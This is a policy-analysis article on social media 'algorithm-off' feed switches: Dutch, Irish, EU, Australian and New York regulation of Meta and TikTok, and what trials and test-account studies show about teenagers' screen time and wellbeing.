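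EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, supports the case, and its *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* overstates the ruling by saying that the appeal court confirmed Meta's unlawful conduct. Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the law, so the appeal judges didn't examine that question. They also inserted the word "alleged" in the passage about ongoing unlawful conduct. Meta has said it will contest the finding in full proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law but doesn't re-examine the facts.

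Neither court decided whether the replacement feed may be worse in other ways. People who chose the chronological feed had to leave it to read their direct messages. Bits of Freedom complained about this but made no specific demand about it. A company could therefore make the choice easy to find and permanent, but still make the chosen feed so inconvenient that people abandon it.

In October 2025, DLA Piper's lawyers asked whether users would all move to the chronological feed. Nine months later, Matteo Fabbri ended his piece for DSA Observatory by asking whether people would use the control at all. Meta could answer both questions from its own records by comparing the number of Dutch users on the non-profiled feed before and after 6 January.

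### Proceedings in Ireland and Brussels

EDRi reports that Meta changed the apps only in the Netherlands because the Dutch order applies only there. A ruling from Ireland, where Meta has its European base, could affect users across the EU. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced on 5 May in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) that it would examine whether users can easily choose a non-profiled feed and whether the apps manipulate them out of doing so. The announcement came thirteen months after the complaint, whereas the Dutch judge took less than four weeks to rule. The regulator appears not to have reached a decision by early December. Meta told the Irish Examiner that it disagreed with any suggestion of a breach and had announced a non-profiled option in 2023.

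The European Commission, which shares responsibility for the largest platforms, has concentrated on their duty to assess and reduce risks to users.

| Regulator and company | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Meta | Finding and keeping a non-profiled feed | Investigations opened, 5 May 2026 |
| Commission, Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 |
| Commission, Meta | "Rabbit holes", or ever more of the same harmful material | Under investigation in July 2026 |
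| Commission, TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 |
| Commission, TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 |

The Commission's preliminary findings are allegations, and the company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

The Meta findings include one claim about the effect of a control on use. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the apps' time-management tools are easy to dismiss and don't meaningfully reduce use, even though some are on by default for teenagers. The Commission says it examined internal Meta data, but its announcement gives no figures. The claim is also about reminders and time limits, not feeds. A following feed that runs out after ten minutes is harder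 to dismiss than a pop-up, but a feed setting that a teenager can reverse in two taps has much the same weakness.

The Commission also doubts that parental controls do enough, because they work only when parents have the skill and time to use them. That criticism applies more to Instagram's new American option than to New York's default, which stays in place if a parent does nothing.

As remedies, the Commission suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, adding effective screen-time breaks and making the ranking less engagement-oriented. It did not suggest a better off switch. TikTok has offered Europeans a non-profiled feed since August 2023, and the Commission still issued both sets of findings against it. Evidently, a platform can't meet its duty to reduce risks just by letting worried users leave the ranked feed.

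In February the European Commission objected that TikTok's endless supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". A company spokesperson called that depiction "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In November the Commission raised a different harm, which comes from what the videos contain. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that shows more videos about sadness or body image the more someone interacts with them. A feed of popular videos might interrupt that pattern without reducing the time people spend on the app, so regulators would need to measure exposure to such videos as well as time.

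TikTok again rejected the findings and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". Its formal reply was still to come, in mid-November, according to Dittmer (2026) in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*. Dittmer also describes Amnesty International research in which a test account posing as a child went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Although an experiment with test accounts can show that the feed is capable of this, it can't measure how many children it happens to or how many would use a switch to get out.

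Dittmer's main complaint is that enforcement is too slow. Regulators have to prove that a platform's efforts fall short without having first set a clear standard, and the Commission took almost 26 months to get from opening the Meta case to preliminary findings on addictive design. She wants binding design rules, with feeds based on what users say they want and companies responsible for proving that their apps are safe. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the basis of the Meta findings contestable and the findings themselves largely strategic and symbolic. Both critics could be right, since vague duties are slow to enforce and easy to dispute. The rule in the Dutch case was much more specific, and the judge could decide most of the case by looking at the screens.

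### What governments estimated before making rules

Australia's communications department expects the digital duty of care package to cost Australian businesses an average of A$1.408 million a year over ten years. That covers new internal systems, replies to the regulator's requests for information, and the time and legal advice needed to understand the law. The estimate appears in *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), a summary by the Office of Impact Analysis, the federal body that reviews estimates of new rules' costs and benefits.

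The figure is for the whole duty of care. The summary links to the *My feed, My Way* announcement, but the eight proposals it lists do not include the feed choice, which has no separate estimate. The summary also contains no estimate of how many people would switch or how much less they would scroll.

The estimate of A$1.408 million is tiny for a change to the country's largest apps. It would pay for about seven engineers at an assumed A$200,000 each. The figure may be reasonable for what it covers, since it is for Australian businesses and the largest platforms are foreign companies. But Australian businesses also include users of the apps, such as a new bakery with 40 followers, and the listed costs leave out any customers the bakery might lose when strangers stop seeing its posts.

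The office didn't check the quality of the evidence behind the package either. The government relied on an earlier review of its online safety law instead of a new impact analysis, and in such cases the office judges only whether the review is relevant and covers the required questions. The review argues for a duty of care, under which services should prevent foreseeable harm and not just remove bad posts. That argument may well be sound, but it doesn't help the minister write the rules on feed choice. There is still time to produce an estimate for those rules.

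New York's SAFE for Kids Act had already made a following feed the default for minors, leaving Attorney General Letitia James to decide how platforms check ages and get parents' consent. State agencies must set out the expected benefits and costs of a proposed rule, but her choices mainly affect the costs of age checks, consent and certification. The benefit of moving a 15-year-old to a following feed comes from the Act. Any figure for that benefit is a forecast until the rules take effect, and the experiments that could support such a forecast used adults.

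Ofcom's rules leave the ranking in place, so Britain is not a close comparison. An estimate of how many harmful posts those rules keep out of children's feeds would not show how much time children spend on the apps when the ranking is removed.

### Checking a switch, and measuring what it does

The European cases suggest seven checks for an algorithm-off switch.

| Check | How to test it | Problem in a real case |
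|---|---|---|
| Every ranked part of the app has an alternative | Open the home, video and comment sections in turn | Facebook Reels had none |
| People can find the control | Ask new users to switch feeds, and time them | Instagram's Android app hid it behind the logo |
| The choice lasts | Switch, visit each section, then close and reopen the app | Meta's apps restored the profiled feed |
| The alternative keeps other functions | Try to read messages without leaving it | Instagram users had to go back to the profiled feed |
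| The alternative does no profiling | Compare accounts with different viewing histories | Auditors could confirm an option but not rule out profiling |
| Everyone entitled to it has it | Test each device and country | Meta's fixes reached only Dutch users, and some of them late |
| It keeps working | Repeat the tests after updates | KPMG couldn't vouch for TikTok's options over the whole period |

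Not all of these are settled law. The Dutch courts left the fourth undecided, and outside Europe the fifth matters only where the rule forbids profiling.

An app could pass every check even if its control had no effect on use, so a regulator also needs counts. The company would report how many people saw the control, how many used it, and how many were still on the alternative feed a day, a month and six months later. It should separate people who chose to switch back from those the app switched back. The Commission has at least recognised this gap. In August 2025 it invited bids for research that would include how often users switch to a non-profiled feed, according to DSA Observatory.

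The regulator should next ask for minutes of use from the company's logs, for everyone offered the switch and not just those who took it. The data should be broken down by age group, part of the app and time of day, since a teenager who moves from the home screen to Reels has changed feeds but is still using the app. One company can't report what its users do on other apps, so measuring displacement requires data from several companies or from a panel of people who let researchers record their phone use.

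The Dutch order created an opportunity to use such data. From January 2026 Meta's apps remembered the choice of feed in the Netherlands but not in Belgium. Let *N* be the average daily minutes on one of the apps in the Netherlands and *B* the average in Belgium. The effect of the new controls is roughly

$$(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose average daily use fell from 50 minutes to 49.2 in the Netherlands and from 48 to 47.5 in Belgium, so the Dutch fall was 0.3 minutes larger. Suppose also that the share of users on the non-profiled feed rose from 1% to 4% in the Netherlands and didn't change in Belgium. If the new controls changed nobody else's use, the additional 3% of Dutch users spent an average of about ten minutes less a day (0.3 ÷ 0.03).

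That calculation assumes that use in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A cold week or a football tournament could easily shift use in one of them by more than 18 seconds, and the Dutch election may have raised use in the autumn before the change. Comparing the Netherlands with several countries over many months would help. The 4% of users who had to wait until March might also be a useful comparison, because they lived in the same country and saw the same news. If Meta picked them at random, they were in effect a control group for about ten weeks, but the comparison would be unreliable if they were waiting because of a technical problem, such as the app crashing on their phones.

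Australia would get a cleaner comparison if platforms sent its notification to randomly assigned groups of users at different times. The package's reporting duties for high-risk services could provide the counts, and a short wellbeing survey sent to every group at the same time would show whether any time saved left people feeling better.

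## What is known about teenagers' use and wellbeing

Nobody appears to have published a trial that moved people under 18 to a following feed or a non-profiled feed and then measured their screen time or wellbeing. Facebook's and Twitter's internal tests probably included some teenagers, because both apps accept users from age 13, but neither company seems to have published separate results for them.

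The experiments that changed people's feeds used adults, and the trials with teenagers limited their time or removed their apps. Any estimate of how a feed change would affect teenagers therefore has to draw on studies of other groups or other kinds of change. A one-hour limit leaves the ranked feed as absorbing as before but cuts off access when the hour is up, perhaps in the middle of a conversation. A following feed gives teenagers less to scroll through without limiting their time.

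This research suggests that a feed switch has a small average effect on teenagers' wellbeing, but the research can't rule out a large benefit or a real loss for some of them.

### Instagram's new option

Instagram's following feed for American teenagers began to appear in December 2026, so there are no results yet. Accounts differ on who can make it the default. Hutchinson reported that teenagers could opt out of recommendations themselves, but Bell corrected her article on 4 December to say that only a supervising parent can change the default, according to the version reprinted in Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a 'Following' feed*. If the correction is right, the first teenagers to have the feed as their default will come from families where a parent has set up supervision and found the setting, and they may differ from other teenagers in many ways.

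Meta has agreed to several other changes. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, a block on access between midnight and 6 a.m., and hidden like counts by default. If American teenagers spend less time on Instagram next summer, the change to the feed will be only one of several possible reasons.

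Instagram's Adam Mosseri said in 2024 that when the company tested a default following feed, people on average used Instagram less and less and became less satisfied with it, though some were happy with the feed and others forgot they had it. Their friends then received fewer likes, comments and messages, he said, and began to use the app less too.

Mosseri was defending the company's refusal to offer the feed, gave no figures in the remarks Bell quotes, and wasn't talking about teenagers in particular. The fall in use is still believable, since it agrees with the 2020 experiment and with other companies' tests. The fall in satisfaction is harder to interpret, because a 15-year-old who finds Instagram more boring might rate it lower but also sleep better as a result.

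Outsiders may not learn much from the settlement's monitoring. JURIST reports that an independent auditor will publish summaries of its findings, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the full reports appear to be confidential. A more promising source is a research foundation that Meta has agreed to set up and supply with data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*.

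### Trials that restricted teenagers' use

*A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* is the closest of these studies to a finished randomised trial, but it is very small. Researchers assigned 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18 to one of three groups for 21 days. Twenty-six gave up smartphones and social media, another 26 did the same but got a basic phone, and 30 carried on as usual. At the end, one or both of the abstaining groups showed tentative improvements in sleep, depressive symptoms, stress and working memory, but these had gone two months later.

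With groups this small, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.75 SD or more, which would be very large for such an intervention. The researchers also measured many outcomes, making it more likely that some would improve by chance. They presented the trial as a test of whether pupils would accept a total ban, and the result was good, with only 13% dropping out. But the ban removed the whole phone, including maps and messages, so the trial provides very little evidence about feeds.

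A larger British study did not assign participants at random. The government commissioned the research firm Savanta to interview 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a month of restrictions in May 2026. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) compares four groups. One was limited to 15 minutes a day on each app, one had no social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., one had no social media apps at all, and one made no changes.

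Many families reported better sleep, calmer moods and more time together. The curfew was the easiest rule to live with and had the most consistent reports of better sleep, even though many teenagers moved their scrolling to earlier in the evening or the next morning. This suggests that the time of day may matter as much as the total time spent. A following feed that cuts 20 minutes of use at 11 p.m. could help a teenager more than one that cuts 20 minutes on the bus home.

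Savanta's team also heard that the teenagers had switched to YouTube, Netflix, television and games. The team had not restricted YouTube or WhatsApp. As a result, in some families that reported less social media use, teenagers spent just as long looking at a screen.

These are people's own accounts, so they can't show whether the restrictions caused the improvements. Families' preferences influenced which group they joined, and some later followed a different rule from the one assigned to them. The month also included a school holiday with good weather. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews* that the families who volunteer for such a study are those keenest to cut back, and that people tend to say yes when asked whether a government measure helped. His statement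 that the study had no control group isn't quite right, but because families partly chose their own groups, comparing them does little to answer his objection.

In the interviews, teenagers who deleted their apps complained most about losing touch with friends, because their group chats and weekend plans were on Snapchat. WhatsApp was a poor substitute, since it needs phone numbers that many of them didn't have. Switching to a following feed would let them keep those chats. The switch would most change TikTok's endless stream of short videos, which was the feature they most often described as hard to stop.

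A much stronger trial is under way in Bradford, in the north of England. *The IRL Trial* (2026), short for "in real life", is registered to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app on their phones will limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day, with none between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. For the other half, the app will only record use. The main outcome is anxiety, and the researchers will also measure depression and wellbeing. The trial runs until May 2027.

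Assigning whole year groups deals with one problem in Savanta's study, where teenagers were cut off while their friends carried on without them. In Bradford, most of a pupil's classmates will have the same limit. But assigning by year group also makes the results less precise, because pupils in the same year group resemble one another and so each adds less information. If there are 36 year groups of 125 pupils, and 1% of the variation in anxiety is between groups, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.12 SD. Adjusting for each pupil's anxiety at the start might lower the detectable effect to 0.09 SD.

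So the trial could miss an effect as small as most of those in this section. It also tests a bigger cut in time than a feed switch is likely to produce. If pupils normally spend three hours a day on social media, a one-hour limit cuts that by two thirds, whereas adults on a chronological feed cut their time by 10% to 20%. If the Bradford trial detects no effect, it would be hard to argue that a feed switch helps the average pupil much by reducing time on social media, though a switch could still help by changing what pupils see.

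*UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026) reports that Britain also plans to ban under-16s from social media, and that more than 300,000 young people will take part in research on how the ban affects mental health. The study is large enough to find small effects, but it too is about losing access rather than changing feeds.

### Changes to ranking and wellbeing

Companies have changed what the ranked feed shows many times, and have sometimes asked users how they felt afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such changes usually move broad measures, such as wellbeing or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The figure is less certain for wellbeing, because the published experiments they cite come from the 2020 election project and were mainly about political attitudes. The X experiment measured life satisfaction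 and found no significant effect among adults.

In 2018, Facebook ran the largest survey of this kind. It had recently changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", including comments and reshares, but had kept some users on the old ranking for six months. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between the two groups. The survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size, or about 0.04, which is still small, if only 5% of respondents were on the old ranking.

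The survey is good evidence that this particular change didn't make the average Facebook user noticeably happier or unhappier. But both groups had a ranked feed throughout, so it doesn't show how a ranked feed compares with an unranked one. People who had become miserable and left Facebook might also have been less likely to answer.

Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, a change closer to teenagers' complaints about the app. Reports of negative social comparison, or feeling worse after comparing oneself with others, fell by 2%, while general wellbeing did not change. If 500 in every 1,000 users had reported such comparisons beforehand, a 2% fall would mean ten fewer. The modest result isn't surprising, since users could still see the photographs themselves.

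A teenager's answer to a question about life satisfaction depends on family, health, friends and upcoming exams, so any one app can shift it only a little. Narrower questions are more likely to detect a change. One company at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it was possible to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but quite difficult to raise their general wellbeing. Instagram also found in 2020 that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common.

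Researchers studying a feed switch could measure narrower outcomes, such as whether a teenager regretted her last session, how late she put the phone down, and whether she saw unwanted posts about dieting or self-harm. Improvements in these would be worthwhile even if life satisfaction didn't change. But showing that a switch improves these outcomes would support a weaker claim than the one many supporters of these laws make, that ranked feeds are a substantial cause of depression and anxiety.

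### From quitting an app to changing its feed

The best evidence on quitting comes from adults whom researchers paid to deactivate their accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that four weeks off Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). A far larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), followed about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 election. It compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users.

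Those effects are small even though participants gave up the whole app. A rough estimate for a feed switch assumes that wellbeing improves in proportion to the time removed:

$$\text{effect of switching}=\text{share of time cut}\times\text{effect of quitting}$$

The last row of the table supposes that teenagers gain twice as much from quitting as the highest figure for adults.

| Assumed effect of quitting | If time falls by 10% | If time falls by 20% |
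|---|---|---|
| 0.041 SD (Instagram, adults, 2020) | 0.004 SD | 0.008 SD |
| 0.060 SD (Facebook, adults, 2020) | 0.006 SD | 0.012 SD |
| 0.09 SD (Facebook, adults, 2018) | 0.009 SD | 0.018 SD |
| 0.18 SD (teenagers, invented) | 0.018 SD | 0.036 SD |

On these assumptions, a teenager who moves to a following feed gains between 0.004 and 0.036 SD from spending less time on the app. If life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10 has an SD of two points, a gain of 0.01 SD is 0.02 points, equivalent to one teenager in 50 moving up by a point while the rest do not change. These figures apply only to teenagers who switch and keep the following feed, so if a law offered the choice and few used it, the average gain across all teenagers would be much lower.

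The true effect could be smaller. People who spend the saved time on another ranked feed, as many did in the 2020 experiment, may gain nothing. People may also give up the least harmful minutes, such as a few at a bus stop, and still scroll for an hour in bed.

The effect could also be larger than the estimate, which counts only time and ignores the change in what people see. It could even exceed the effect of quitting. Suppose recommended posts lower a teenager's wellbeing by 0.10 SD and contact with her friends on the same app raises it by 0.04 SD. Quitting would remove both and improve her wellbeing by 0.06 SD, while a following feed would remove only the recommendations and improve it by 0.10 SD. As far as the published trials show, nobody has measured these two effects separately in teenagers. Some teenagers in Savanta's study missed their group chats, which gives some reason to think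 that the benefit of contact with friends is real.

An effect of 0.01 SD is also very hard to detect. A simple trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. A study of a few hundred teenagers that finds no effect of a feed on general wellbeing therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an effect of this size exists. If a study that small finds a large effect, chance is a likely explanation.

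### What ranked feeds show to teenage accounts

How much the change in posts matters depends on what the ranked feed was showing. Amnesty and other researchers have studied what these feeds show by setting up fake teenage accounts and recording the recommendations.

For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts in four countries with the age set to 13. The researchers paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health, and recorded the first half hour. One account received a video about suicide in under three minutes. Accounts with usernames that hinted at worries about weight received about three times as many harmful videos as the others, and 12 times as many about self-harm and suicide. TikTok objected that the accounts didn't behave like real viewers.

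For *Safer Scrolling*, Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues (2024) tried to make their TikTok accounts more realistic by first interviewing young people who had engaged with extreme content. They then built the accounts around the interests of typical teenage boys, such as loneliness or self-improvement. Over five days, the share of recommended videos with misogynistic content rose from 13% to 56%.

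Like Amnesty's test, these studies can't show how often real teenagers' feeds fill with harmful videos. They use few accounts, and the researchers choose which videos to linger on, while real teenagers also watch videos about football and cooking and get jokes from friends. The label "harmful" can also be too broad, since a video about recovering from an eating disorder and one that promotes starvation may both count as being about eating disorders.

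They also don't show what the same accounts would have seen with the ranking off. A new account that follows nobody would see nothing on a following feed, while an established user would see posts from the accounts they follow, which may already include a dozen dieting influencers. A feed of popular videos might move everyone's exposure towards the average, as random posts did on the Indian app.

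Violetta Wilk, a marketing researcher at Edith Cowan University, notes in the Scimex collection that harm comes from peer influence, online communities and users' own choices as well as from feeds. Turning off a feed's algorithm does not stop cruelty in a group chat.

### How an average can hide a large effect

Ranked feeds could seriously harm a few teenagers and barely affect the rest, and the average effect would still look small. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Their example is diet videos, which may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The table shows three hypothetical groups of teenagers who switch to a following feed, all with the same average gain.

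| Who changes | Effect on them | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.01 SD | +0.01 SD |
| 5% of teenagers | +0.20 SD | +0.01 SD |
| 3% gain and 1% lose | +0.50 SD and −0.50 SD | +0.01 SD |

Readers couldn't distinguish these three cases if a trial reported only the average, but the cases call for different policies. In the first, the feed hardly matters to anyone. In the second, a default might be justified for the sake of one teenager in 20. The third is the hardest to set policy for, because the same rule that helps three teenagers a great deal hurts a fourth just as much.

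*Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a review for the British science and technology department (DSIT), warns that public debate often confuses effects on individuals with effects on the population. A parent whose daughter became ill after months of dieting videos may be right to blame the feed, but her daughter's case doesn't show what the feed does to most girls. A company would also be wrong to conclude from a finding of no average effect that the feed played no part in this girl's illness, even if the finding holds for most girls.

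In an exploratory analysis from the large deactivation study, the benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to come mainly from women under 25, the participants closest to teenage girls. Researchers who check enough subgroups will find a striking result by chance, so this one needs a separate test. Still, it is a reason to expect that Instagram affects a 16-year-old girl more than it affects the average adult.

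Detecting an effect on the few vulnerable teenagers would also be much easier than detecting the average effect, provided researchers can identify them beforehand. In the second row of the table, a trial needs about 392 affected teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting their gain of 0.20 SD. To find them, researchers would have to screen about 7,840 teenagers per group, a twentieth of the 157,000 needed to detect the average gain of 0.01 SD. Companies could use their logs to pick out the accounts that see the most videos about self-harm or extreme dieting. YouTube has done something similar with its recommendations, reducing the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

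### What some teenagers could lose

The teenagers harmed by an algorithm-off switch might be those with the fewest people to follow. Megan Lim, who leads research on young people's health at Australia's Burnet Institute, says in the Scimex collection that social media can help LGBTQ young people find support and explore their identity. A gay 14-year-old in a small town may know nobody else who is gay. A feed limited to his classmates' posts won't change that, but a ranked feed might show him someone else who is gay before he knows what to search for.

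Recommendations could also help a girl with a rare illness, or a boy who has just moved to a new country. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reviews studies in which recommendations led people to useful information about mental health and to others who had been through the same thing. It also cites studies in which people said that recommendations triggered or worsened their distress, so recommendations can help a lonely teenager at one time and upset her at another.

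Teenagers without algorithmic recommendations can still search, as Judge Davila pointed out in the California case. Search is little help to a teenager who doesn't yet have a word for what he feels, but some apparent benefits of recommendations actually come from search. For example, a 17-year-old in Savanta's study looks up school topics on TikTok because the explanations are quicker than on YouTube, and a following feed wouldn't prevent that.

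A teenager who switches from a ranked feed to a following feed keeps the accounts she already follows. If she found a support group through the ranked feed last year and followed it, its posts will appear in her following feed, perhaps more reliably than before. A 13-year-old who starts on a following feed does not yet have a list of accounts built up this way.

Supporters of a switch can also answer that nobody has to use it. That is true under Australia's plan and for teenagers who control their own settings, but not for under-16s in California, and in New York it is true only if a parent consents. A gay teenager whose parents would be hostile if they knew may not want to explain to them why he needs recommendations. He could give a different reason, but if they refuse, he has no other way to restore the feed.

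No one knows how many teenagers this affects. Lim's comment is about social media as a whole, and teenagers may find support there more through search, group chats and follow lists than through the ranked feed. Researchers could survey LGBTQ teenagers about how they first found the accounts that helped them, which would be far cheaper than a trial.

The loss also depends on what replaces the personalized feed. A feed of nationally popular videos would rarely include a small support group, and a feed limited to followed accounts would include it only for teenagers who already knew about it. A feed based on topics the teenager chooses could include the group without tracking what he watches. New York would probably allow such a feed, but he would have to pick the topic on a phone that his parents may check.
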